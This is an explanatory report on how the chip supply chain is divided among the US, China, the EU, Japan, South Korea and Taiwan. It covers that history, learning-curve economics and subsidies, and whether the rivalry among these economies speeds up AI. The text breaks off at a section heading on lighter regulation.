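# Technological competition among the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its effect on the pace of AI

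## Six economies and what each contributes to AI

The United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the main centres of the technology behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each leads in at least one part of it and depends on the others for the rest. Decades of open trade produced this division of labour. Governments in all six now subsidise their own industries, and several restrict what their firms may sell abroad, largely because they regard chips and AI as matters of national security. People who study this competition disagree about whether it will bring very powerful AI systems sooner, delay them, or make little difference.

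Much of the competition concerns chips. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters through repeated calculation over large amounts of data, and the trained model needs further calculation for every answer it produces. Both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere*, a chapter by Yeung, Huang and Xing in a 2023 report on global value chains, found that no economy's chip industry can do without foreign technology and materials.

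### One processor, from design to data centre

Nvidia, a California company, designs the processors for Vera Rubin, its 2026 AI computing platform. Its engineers describe the circuits in code, software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors, and simulations check the layout before anyone makes a chip. Yeung and colleagues put the cost of designing one chip for the 5-nanometre process, the most advanced in 2020, at more than $540 million. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factory. American firms took 68% of fabless sales in 2021, Taiwanese firms 21% and Chinese firms 9%, while South Korean, European and Japanese firms had about 1% each.

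Those shares cover chips of every kind, and the American lead is larger in AI processors. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates, attributes over 60% of the total computing power of AI chips to Nvidia and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the market at over 80%. The two figures probably differ because Google and Amazon install many of their chips in their own data centres, so those chips count towards the world's computing power but are not sold on the market.

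Designers in turn depend on a few software vendors. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, all based in the United States, had 75% of the market for chip design software in 2021, according to Yeung and colleagues. The German group Siemens has owned Mentor since 2017. Many designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, and the largest licensor, Arm, is British.

The finished layout goes to a factory, which prints it on silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove part of the coating, other machines etch or deposit material in the uncovered areas, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors,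 which the German firm Zeiss supplies. Yeung and colleagues trace the technology's foundations to a programme that the US Department of Energy funded in the 1990s. ASML still builds the light sources in California, which gives the US government some say over where the machines go.

Lithography is one of more than 50 types of equipment in a chip factory. Japanese firms are strong in several of the others and even stronger in materials. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the coating itself, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO produce silicon wafers. In equipment, Japanese firms compete with American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put world sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025 and sales of materials at $73.2 billion. Japan also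 has Kioxia, a large maker of storage chips. Kioxia earned 15% of global revenue from NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, in the third quarter of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球 NAND 闪存营收环比增 23% 创新高，三星领跑* (2026). That share understates Japan's importance, because several other firms could replace Kioxia's chips, while a factory that loses its coating supplier may take a long time to qualify another.

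Fabrication takes place mostly in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and it makes Nvidia's processors. A wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, over about twelve weeks on average. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4%. The gap is wider for the most advanced chips, of which TSMC made well over 85% in 2022 by the count of Yeung and colleagues. TrendForce also reported that demand for AI chips had filled TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines completely. (The nanometre labels name generations of the process and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.)

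Few firms can afford to follow, because a leading factory costs $20 billion or more. Money alone is not enough, and Intel, the American company that invented the microprocessor, has had repeated setbacks with advanced processes since the late 2010s. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reported that TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. High-performance computing, which includes more than AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter.

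A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips, and the packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from South Korea. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and Micron of the United States had 18%, according to Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). These shares are rounded, but they leave no room for a Chinese supplier of any size. In DRAM, the wider class of working memory that includes HBM, China's CXMT had 9% of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

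South Korea's lead in HBM is secure for now, but its firms' market shares change quickly. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in a year, and Samsung's rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. Industry sources cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) expected SK hynix to supply about two-thirds of the HBM4 Nvidia needed for the generation of memory used in Vera Rubin. Kim's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in June that all three makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, had qualified and were producing HBM4. Micron is an American company, but it is adding capacity in Taiwan and Singapore, so the United States still relies on Asian production.

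China supplies materials, components and assembly for AI hardware, and it is also a large buyer of chips. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors that position wafers inside chipmaking machines, and are also used in the hard disks and cooling fans of data centres. Other rare-earth compounds polish wafers and protect the inner walls of etching machines. Chinese factories make circuit boards, power equipment and optical connectors for data centres. In 2019, more than 20% of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing took place in China, compared with 53% in Taiwan. China's share of world chip imports grew from 1% in 1995 to 23% in 2019, according to *When Globalisation Meets Geopolitics in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Lee, 2023), which lists the size of this market among the main obstacles to a separation.

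Finally, contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the processors into servers. Buyers, mostly American, install these by the thousand. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. MUFG estimates that the United States has about 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Together, these two estimates imply roughly 15 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3 million for China. They come from different dates and are based on chip specifications, so the ratio between the two countries is more reliable than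 the totals.

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use this compute to train most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind, though analysts disagree about how far. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

### The six economies side by side

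| Economy | Strongest position | Main dependence on the others | Leading firms | Latest share, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Processor design, design software, data centres, frontier models | Fabrication in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, EUV machines from the Netherlands, rare earths from China | Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | MUFG: about 75% of frontier AI compute, 2025–26 |
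| China | Rare earths, electronics manufacturing, open-weight models | Advanced processors, HBM, chipmaking equipment, design software | Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, DeepSeek, Alibaba | MUFG: 15% of frontier AI compute, 2025–26; TrendForce: 5.4% of the foundry market (SMIC), Q2 2026 |
| European Union | EUV lithography | American processors and cloud services, fabrication in Taiwan | ASML, Zeiss, Siemens | All sales of EUV machines (ASML), 2026; MUFG: under 5% of frontier AI compute, 2025–26 |
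| Japan | Chip materials, some types of equipment | American processors, fabrication in Taiwan | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO, JSR, Kioxia | ITHome: 15% of NAND flash revenue (Kioxia), Q3 2026, which is not Japan's strongest field |
| South Korea | HBM and other memory | Japanese materials, EUV machines, orders from American designers | SK hynix, Samsung | Jie: 83% of HBM revenue (SK hynix and Samsung), Q2 2026 |
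| Taiwan | Fabrication of advanced chips | EUV machines, Japanese materials, orders from American designers | TSMC, Foxconn | TrendForce: 72.5% of the foundry market (TSMC), Q2 2026 |

An economy's power over the others depends on how soon its customers could find another supplier, and its share of revenue is a poor measure of that. Design software makes up only about 3% of the chip market, yet no one designs an advanced processor without it. Buyers of EUV machines have no other supplier. These positions also give some governments more freedom to act than others. Lee describes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as "in-between countries", which matter to both the United States and China and tend not to side wholly with either.

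### Export controls and chokepoints

An export control forbids the sale of a technology to certain destinations or buyers, or allows it only under licence. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations that firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to, and the United States added Huawei to it in 2019. China's share of fabless chip sales fell from 15% in 2020 to 9% in 2021, which Yeung and colleagues attribute to American sanctions on Huawei and its design subsidiary.

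A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that one government can cut others off from it. The United States and its allies hold chokepoints in EUV machines and design software, and China holds one in refined rare earths. In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

### What "faster" can mean

Transformative AI is AI that would change economies and societies about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on effects, so a model that outscored every human expert in exams would not qualify if its use changed little about how people work and live.

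When people argue about whether competition makes AI "faster", some mean that transformative AI will arrive earlier, no matter where, and others mean that one economy will progress faster. One can happen without the other. If Chinese developers halve the gap with American developers, Chinese AI has sped up, but the date at which anyone first builds transformative AI may not change. If an export control stops a shipment of processors to China while TSMC is producing at full capacity, an American buyer will probably take them. China then slows down, the United States speeds up, and the first transformative AI could arrive earlier or later as a result.

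Economies also differ in how well they put AI to use in firms, hospitals and government offices. An economy can do this well without training any frontier model, because it can rent foreign models or download open-weight ones. An economy with excellent laboratories can still be slow to adopt AI.

The main question below is whether competition among the six economies changes when transformative AI first arrives anywhere. National progress and wider use of AI matter here when they affect that date, for instance when a rival close behind makes the leader invest more, or when revenue from users pays for the next round of training.

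There are three views on how this rivalry affects the pace of AI. The first is that it speeds AI up, because governments that fear falling behind spend more, remove obstacles for their developers and keep several independent efforts going at once. The second is that it slows AI down, because restrictions and duplicated factories make compute more expensive, divide markets and cut researchers off from one another's work. The third is that companies set the pace whatever governments do, because they raise most of the money, build most of the data centres and compete with each other for customers. On this view, government policy mainly affects where the work happens.

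## How trade produced several centres of advanced technology

The chip industry began in the United States. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and in the 1950s engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the integrated circuit, which put several transistors on one piece of semiconductor. From the 1960s, American firms moved parts of the work to Asia and licensed their technology to foreign companies, and many eventually stopped manufacturing altogether. The foreign factories improved with practice, and some overtook the American ones.

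Governments took part from the start. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a working paper by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026). These orders let producers learn to make chips in quantity before there was much of a civilian market. The military also required its contractors to share technology, and American antitrust policy helped knowledge spread further, eventually to foreign firms.

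### Offshore assembly, licences and the foundry

Chips suit long-distance trade because they are valuable and weigh little. In the 1960s the last stage of production, cutting up the finished wafer and packaging each chip, took a lot of manual labour. Fairchild moved this stage to Hong Kong in 1961. *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (Bown, 2020) describes the move as the industry's first foreign direct investment. Other American firms followed in search of lower wages. General Instrument, Texas Instruments and the Dutch company Philips built assembly plants in Taiwan, and American firms opened similar plants in South Korea.

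Packaging chips teaches a workforce little about making wafers, so Asian firms needed licences to learn how to make them. A licence is a contract that lets one company use another's patent or process for a fee. It can save the buyer years of research and earns the seller extra money from work already done, but the seller may also be training a competitor. Micron licensed memory technology to Samsung in 1983, and in 1992 Micron asked the US government for duties on Samsung's chips.

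Chip design and manufacturing separated later. Until the 1980s most chip companies designed, made and tested their own products, so a new company needed enough money for a factory. Foundries removed that obstacle by making chips for many designers, which keeps expensive machines busy and spreads their cost over more chips. Nvidia, founded in 1993, never had to build a factory. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that fabless firms, which design chips but don't manufacture them, now account for about 90% of all semiconductor companies and about a third of the industry's revenue.

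An industry tends to stay where it has settled because engineers, suppliers and customers gain from being close to one another. Economists call these gains agglomeration externalities, and *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) calls Silicon Valley's early chip industry the canonical example. Trade therefore produced a few large chipmaking clusters, each with its own speciality, rather than spreading the industry evenly around the world.

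### The learning curve

Learning-by-doing is the fall in unit cost as a producer makes more of a product. In chipmaking, much of it comes from higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. If 40 of them work, each good chip costs $250. If engineers find the causes of the defects and raise that number to 80, each good chip costs $125.

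Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry's unit cost falls by about 22% each time its experience doubles. If experience is simply the foundry's total output so far, doubling that output lowers the cost of a chip to about 78% of its starting level. Fourfold output (two doublings) lowers it to about 61%, and tenfold output (about 3.3 doublings) to about 44%. These figures assume that wages, input prices and chip quality stay the same.

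A firm with ten times its rival's experience can therefore make a profit at a price that would bankrupt the rival. The low price brings in more orders, which add to the firm's experience and reduce its costs again. Firms anticipate this and set lower prices. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that chips from Taiwan would typically have cost about 9% more, and chips from Japan about 2% more, if foundries there had ignored how current sales would reduce later costs. A subsidy also lowers the price, which raises sales and adds to the experience that makes later chips cheaper.

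On this arithmetic alone, the first company to make a product would keep the market for good. Two things prevent that. Experience with one generation of chips is only partly useful for the next, so leaders lose some of their advantage whenever the technology changes. Knowledge also leaks to other firms. Goldberg and colleagues include both effects in their measure of experience:

Experience = 1 + own output of this technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other economies' output of this technology

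All outputs are totals to date. Unit cost is proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.364, so it falls by about 22% each time experience doubles. Because the weight is 0.14, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made in another economy.

That small weight makes a large difference to a newcomer. If the leader has made 1,000 units and nobody else has made any, a newcomer with no spillovers would start with an experience of 1 against the leader's 1,001, and its unit cost would be about twelve times as high. With the estimated spillover, it starts at about 140, and its cost is about twice the leader's. A government or a rich parent company can cover a gap of that size for a few years. Usually several producers came earlier, and their combined output is often more than seven times that of any single foundry. Followers can then gain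 more from foreign experience than from their own.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest several ways this knowledge may spread. A chip designer that buys from foundries in two countries can tell one what it learned from the other. An equipment maker such as ASML may work out a solution with TSMC and bring it to its next customer. Engineers change employers, and firms license technology or build plants abroad. The data do not show which route matters most. All of them depend on decisions by companies, which can also refuse to share.

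### How reliable the estimate is

The estimate comes from a survey of fabless companies, which reported the prices they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. It contains 17,089 responses and covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies, but no memory chips. The survey does not include costs, so Goldberg and colleagues infer them from prices with a model of how foundries compete. The model treats each economy as a single producer because the survey records the economy where each wafer was made but not the foundry.

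The result depends heavily on which kinds of learning the model allows:

| What a foundry can learn from | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Its own output of all technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Its own output of all technologies, and other economies' output of the same one | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

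Prices for 90-nanometre wafers show why accounting for spillovers between foundries raises the estimated learning rate. Taiwanese and Japanese foundries started with high prices and cut them quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at lower prices, which then fell slowly. In a model without spillovers, the slow fall in China implies that foundries learn little. If the Chinese foundries had already learned from earlier producers, that would explain their low starting price, and the estimated learning rate would be higher.

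Subsidies could also explain a low starting price, if they were largest when production began. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that followers in several other economies also entered at lower prices than the leaders. Their estimates have changed a good deal between versions. For the model in which foundries learn from all their own technologies, the estimate rose from 4.7% in the first version, as summarised in NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), to 12.4% now. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

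Older evidence from a different kind of chip, DRAM memory, supports a figure near 20%. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of these chips, made by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. According to Bown, they found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output and that some of the learning crossed borders. Strong learning is therefore well supported for memory and plausible for foundries, though the exact size of the spillover for foundries is uncertain.

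### Japan's rise and the agreement of 1986

Japan was the first country to catch up with the United States. In the 1950s its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which firms could license foreign chip technology and guaranteed the payments. Goldberg and colleagues cite research showing that MITI forced changes in favour of the Japanese firm in 40% of the cases submitted to it. From 1976 to 1979 MITI also sponsored joint research by Japanese chipmakers on circuits with very large numbers of transistors.

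Japanese firms had commercial advantages as well. Most of the big chipmakers also made consumer electronics or computers, so they were their own customers. Ten firms accounted for 80% of Japan's chip production and half of its consumption. Many belonged to business groups with a large bank, which let them keep investing during downturns, when smaller American firms could not borrow. High American interest rates and a strong dollar widened this advantage in the early 1980s. Japanese manufacturers took the lead in DRAM in 1981, according to Bartl's *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. By the end of 1985, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American firms still making DRAM for sale to others.

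American chipmakers asked their government for help, complaining that Japanese firms were selling memory abroad below cost (dumping) and that they could not sell their own chips in Japan. In 1984 they had 83% of their home market and 55% of the European market, but only 11% of the Japanese one. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, shows that economists in the US government doubted the chipmakers' complaints. American firms received at least as much public support as Japanese ones, and nobody could name a current Japanese rule that kept American chips out. Duties were about to take effect despite these doubts, and Japan agreed to a settlement in July 1986.

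Under the agreement, the US Department of Commerce set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. The Japanese government promised to prevent sales below those prices in the United States and to monitor prices elsewhere. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised that the American industry expected foreign companies to hold slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The two governments later disagreed about whether this was a promise.

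MITI could raise export prices only by getting firms to produce and export less. Many firms ignored the ministry at first. In April 1987 the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions, and the firms then complied. The price of a 256K DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although chip prices normally fall fast. Irwin attributes the rise to both the production cuts under the agreement and a boom in computer sales.

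The outcome was different from what American chipmakers had wanted. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit memory chips alone, money they could spend on the next generation. Micron and Texas Instruments also did well, but American computer makers paid more for memory, and none of the American companies that had left DRAM returned to it. A group of American companies planned a joint producer, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would commit to it. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market did, however, reach 20.2% at the end of 1992.

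### Samsung and South Korea's memory industry

South Korean companies gained from the shortage of memory chips. The agreement limited their Japanese competitors but not them, and high prices let them earn money while they were still learning. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from about 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, according to Bown, though a change in customs categories makes the comparison inexact.

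The agreement sped up South Korea's entry but did not cause it. The government had named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977–1981, when income per person was about the same as in Guatemala. It protected the home market, built an industrial estate for chips and computers, and set up a public research institute, ETRI, that worked with large conglomerates. Through the 1980s the state paid for most of the country's semiconductor research.

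In 1983, three years before the agreement, Samsung decided to make DRAM. With a licence from Micron, it developed a 64K DRAM the same year. Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* credits the company with cutting factory construction time from the usual two or three years to six months. When prices fall quickly, a delay in opening a factory means that its first chips sell for much less.

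Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai also learned from many foreign partners. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 technology alliances between these three companies and foreign firms from 1983 to 1985. Most of the partners were American. Japanese firms shared much less, because they expected the South Koreans to become competitors. South Korean makers did overtake Japanese ones in the world DRAM market in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. SK hynix grew out of the chip businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar.

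### TSMC and the foundry business

Taiwan had no conglomerates of that size, so its government took more of the early risk. In the 1970s it set up a public pilot plant, where state researchers learned to make chips in cooperation with the American company RCA. The researchers then began working on design tools and other stages of production. Their institute passed the technology to private industry through licences and new companies, including United Microelectronics Corporation in 1980.

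TSMC followed in 1987. The Taiwanese government provided $100 million, and Philips joined as a partner. Morris Chang, who had spent much of his career as an executive at Texas Instruments, proposed that the company work only as a foundry. TSMC had no chips of its own to sell, so customers did not have to worry that it would compete with them.

The learning curve helps explain why this worked so well. TSMC gained experience from all its customers' combined sales, whereas a company that makes only its own chips gains experience only from its own sales. What TSMC learned on one process also helped with the next. The plan depended on open trade because most of the customers were abroad.

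The industry also moved closer to the places where people assembled computers and phones. *Explaining Geographic Shifts of Chip Making toward East Asia and Market Dynamics* puts East Asia's share of world chipmaking capacity at 60% in 2000, almost half of it in Japan, and over 80% by the late 2010s. Asian companies funded most of the new capacity, and few American or European firms relocated. The article attributes the growth largely to demand, because device makers in the region needed chips and designers wanted to work closely with their foundries. It draws on industry data and interviews with executives at 15 chip companies, who may give more credit to customers than to subsidies. Demand helps explain why TSMC and Samsung grew so large, though it would not explain on its own how they came to exist.

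### EUV lithography

The machines that print the finest chip patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and their history is more international than that of any of these companies. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. American researchers at Bell Labs and government laboratories also worked on the technique. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed the company EUV LLC to pay for further work at three US national laboratories, continuing the programme that the Department of Energy had funded earlier in the decade.

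The American chipmakers then needed a company to turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan were the leading makers of lithography machines, but the US government was reluctant to help Japanese competitors so soon after the dispute over memory chips. ASML, which Philips had co-founded in 1984, joined the American programme in 1999. It bought the American lithography company Silicon Valley Group in 2001 and Cymer, the Californian maker of its light sources, in 2013. Zeiss developed the mirrors, and Japanese firms developed coatings for the new wavelength.

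The work took far longer than planned, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research. Chipmakers first used EUV machines in large-scale production around 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. By then Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV, which left ASML without a competitor.

### China's entry into chip production

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and soon afterwards signed an agreement that removed tariffs on many information technology products. Foreign companies were already moving electronics assembly to China, and they now moved much more of it. By 2005 China was the world's largest buyer of chips, and by 2012 it bought more than half of the world's chips. Many left the country inside phones and computers.

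China's chip production grew as well. In 2000, the city of Shanghai helped finance SMIC, a foundry modelled on TSMC. Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC built factories in China over the following years. China accounted for 20% of world chip exports in 2019, but Bown notes that the chips it made were at least a generation or two behind the most advanced ones.

Chinese governments had been trying to build a chip industry since the 1960s, with many of the tools that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used. Goldberg and colleagues attribute China's weaker results mainly to its limited access to technology. They draw on research by Minnich, who argues that China had little bargaining power in chips until the 2010s. It could make foreign carmakers share technology in return for access to Chinese buyers, but most of the chips it imported went into goods for export, so it had less to offer chipmakers.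 Its position improved as Chinese consumers grew richer, and a national investment fund gave domestic firms much more money from 2014.

Politics also limited China's access to foreign technology. Taiwan restricted its chip companies' investment in China, partly to protect national security. In 2003, TSMC sued SMIC in American courts for infringing its patents and stealing its trade secrets, including by hiring TSMC engineers. TSMC won in 2009 and received $175 million and a 10% stake in SMIC. China still gained knowledge through hiring, investment and trade, but on worse terms than South Korea and Taiwan had.

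### Open markets, subsidies and alliances

Trade in chips was fairly free for only about two decades, from the 1990s to 2018, and this made existing centres much larger. In the early 1980s, chip tariffs were 17% in the European Economic Community and 30% in South Korea. The United States restricted memory imports from Japan in 1986, put duties on South Korean chips from 1992, and charged more than 90% on one type of Taiwanese memory chip until 2002. Tariffs fell substantially in the 1990s, when Samsung and TSMC were already in business. In 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on chips from China.

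Access to foreign customers mattered throughout, even when governments managed the trade. The domestic markets of Taiwan and South Korea were too small to absorb the output of a modern chip factory, and without exports their firms could not have gained production experience and cut costs as fast as they did. But open trade was not enough. Hong Kong had the first offshore chip assembly plant and very few trade barriers, yet it never became a major chipmaker.

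State support is the clearest difference between Hong Kong and the Asian economies that succeeded. Goldberg and colleagues find it in every successful follower they examined, mostly in the early years, with private companies taking over as the industry matured. How much each government gave is harder to establish. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that in 2004–2019 production cost 4% to 7% less in other economies than in Taiwan, after allowing for wages and differences in the chips, and they interpret the gap as subsidy. China's figure, about 6%, is close to those for Japan and South Korea. But this method would also count any cost advantage missing from the model as subsidy, and an OECD study found that Taiwan gave substantial support as well.

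Subsidies worked best where foreign firms were willing to share their technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American partners in the Cold War, and the company that received American research on EUV was from the Netherlands, an American ally. China spent heavily for decades without the same access, and its chipmakers remained behind. This comparison suggests that alliances strongly influenced which countries reached the most advanced technology, though it rests on only a few cases, and China's weak bargaining power may explain part of the difference.

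Nobody has measured the three influences separately, and they probably depended on one another. Subsidies got factories started, American partners supplied much of the knowledge, and exports gave the factories enough work to become good at making chips. Of the three, open markets did most to make chips cheap for everyone, including the companies that now buy them for AI. Early state support and access to American technology are a better explanation than open markets for why the leading factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.

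## The view that rivalry speeds AI up

During the Cold War, orders from the US military gave American chipmakers their first large market. People who believe that rivalry speeds up AI expect competition with China to have a similar effect, by bringing in public money, weakening domestic opposition, easing regulation and increasing the number of separate attempts to develop the technology.

The Trump administration has made the case most forcefully. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and concludes that Americans must innovate faster than their competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters in September 2026, "We can't lose the AI race to China, right?",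 according to *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. The aim has support in both parties, according to Quaggin's report on a June congressional hearing, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026).

These statements show that American leaders want to win, but not that AI is arriving sooner, because a government can announce a race and change very little. The case that rivalry speeds AI up therefore depends on what governments do because they fear losing.

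### Public money

Research competes with roads, welfare and tax cuts for public money, and its benefits often come years later. A foreign rival gives politicians a reason to pay for it now. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put its cost at 0.4% of US GDP and say the need to develop nuclear weapons before anyone else drove it. If that is an annual share, the same share of today's US economy, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion a year.

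In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a similar programme for AI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation did not specify an amount of funding.

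Chips have received much more definite support:

| Date | Programme | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, first phase | 138.7 billion yuan (about $23 billion) |
| October 2019 | The same fund, second phase | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) |
| August 2022 | US CHIPS and Science Act | $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories |
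| May 2024 | The Chinese fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) |

The Chinese fund buys shares in chip companies, while the American act mostly funds grants, so the sums are not strictly comparable. The sums also leave out money from Chinese provinces and cities, and an American tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress set at 25% in 2022 and raised to 35% in 2025.

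Fear of a rival in AI cannot explain all of this spending. China set up its fund in 2014, before AI was a major subject of dispute with the United States, because it wanted to rely less on imported chips. Congress passed the CHIPS Act after the pandemic's chip shortages and four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivalry in AI better explains the third phase of China's fund, which followed the American export controls of October 2022 on AI processors and chipmaking equipment.

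The subsidies also have less effect on AI than their size suggests. The CHIPS Act provides about $10 billion a year over five years, and TSMC alone spent four times that on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the money pays companies to build in one country what they would otherwise have built in another. A subsidised factory in Arizona increases the supply of processors only if TSMC would not otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan.

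### Creative insecurity

New technology also needs political consent, because it can destroy jobs and whole industries, and the people who stand to lose can vote, lobby and strike. In a feature excerpted by Georgia Tech, the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor said that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he argues that a country's success in science and technology depends on how its domestic rivalries compare with the threats it faces from abroad.

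He calls the favourable condition "creative insecurity". The book summary *The Politics of Innovation* (2017) quotes his definition, which amounts to a subtraction:

Creative insecurity = perceived threat of economic or military competition from abroad − perceived danger from political and economic rivals at home

Suppose a government wants to allow driverless lorries and lorry drivers object. If nothing threatens the country, the government gains little by overruling them and may lose their votes. If people believe a hostile neighbour is building the same technology, delay looks dangerous and the drivers find fewer allies, even if the threat isn't real.

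Taylor gave two examples in a talk that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, summarised in *The Politics of Innovation* (2018). American research accelerated sharply after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. He suggested that Finland may have held back during the Cold War because economic disruption could have endangered peace. It innovated much more once its main worry was economic competition.

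Finland doesn't fit well with the idea that every foreign threat speeds up technology. Its neighbour, the Soviet Union, was far stronger, and by Taylor's own account the danger made Finland more cautious. The theory can allow for this by giving more weight to the domestic side of the subtraction. But neither side has an obvious unit of measurement, so a supporter could choose weights that fit many outcomes.

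State support was important in South Korea and Taiwan, and the theory helps explain why those governments gave it when others at the same level of income did not, which the history of chips leaves open. Both faced a hostile neighbour, whereas Guatemala, which was about as rich per person as South Korea in the late 1970s, was fighting a civil war. The comparison fits Taylor's idea, though two or three countries prove little. Taylor lists Taiwan and South Korea among the countries whose innovation has grown fastest. A threat may persuade a government to act, but someone still has to build the links between scientists, businesses and sources of money to which, according to ITIF, Taylor credits Taiwan's success.

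Fear of China has united American politicians on the goal of leading in AI, but they still argue about the technology. Blanche said in September 2026 that Democratic senators had raised the dangers of AI because elections were two months away. Under Taylor's theory, opponents of AI will gain influence if such disputes grow faster than the fear of China.

### Lighter regulation

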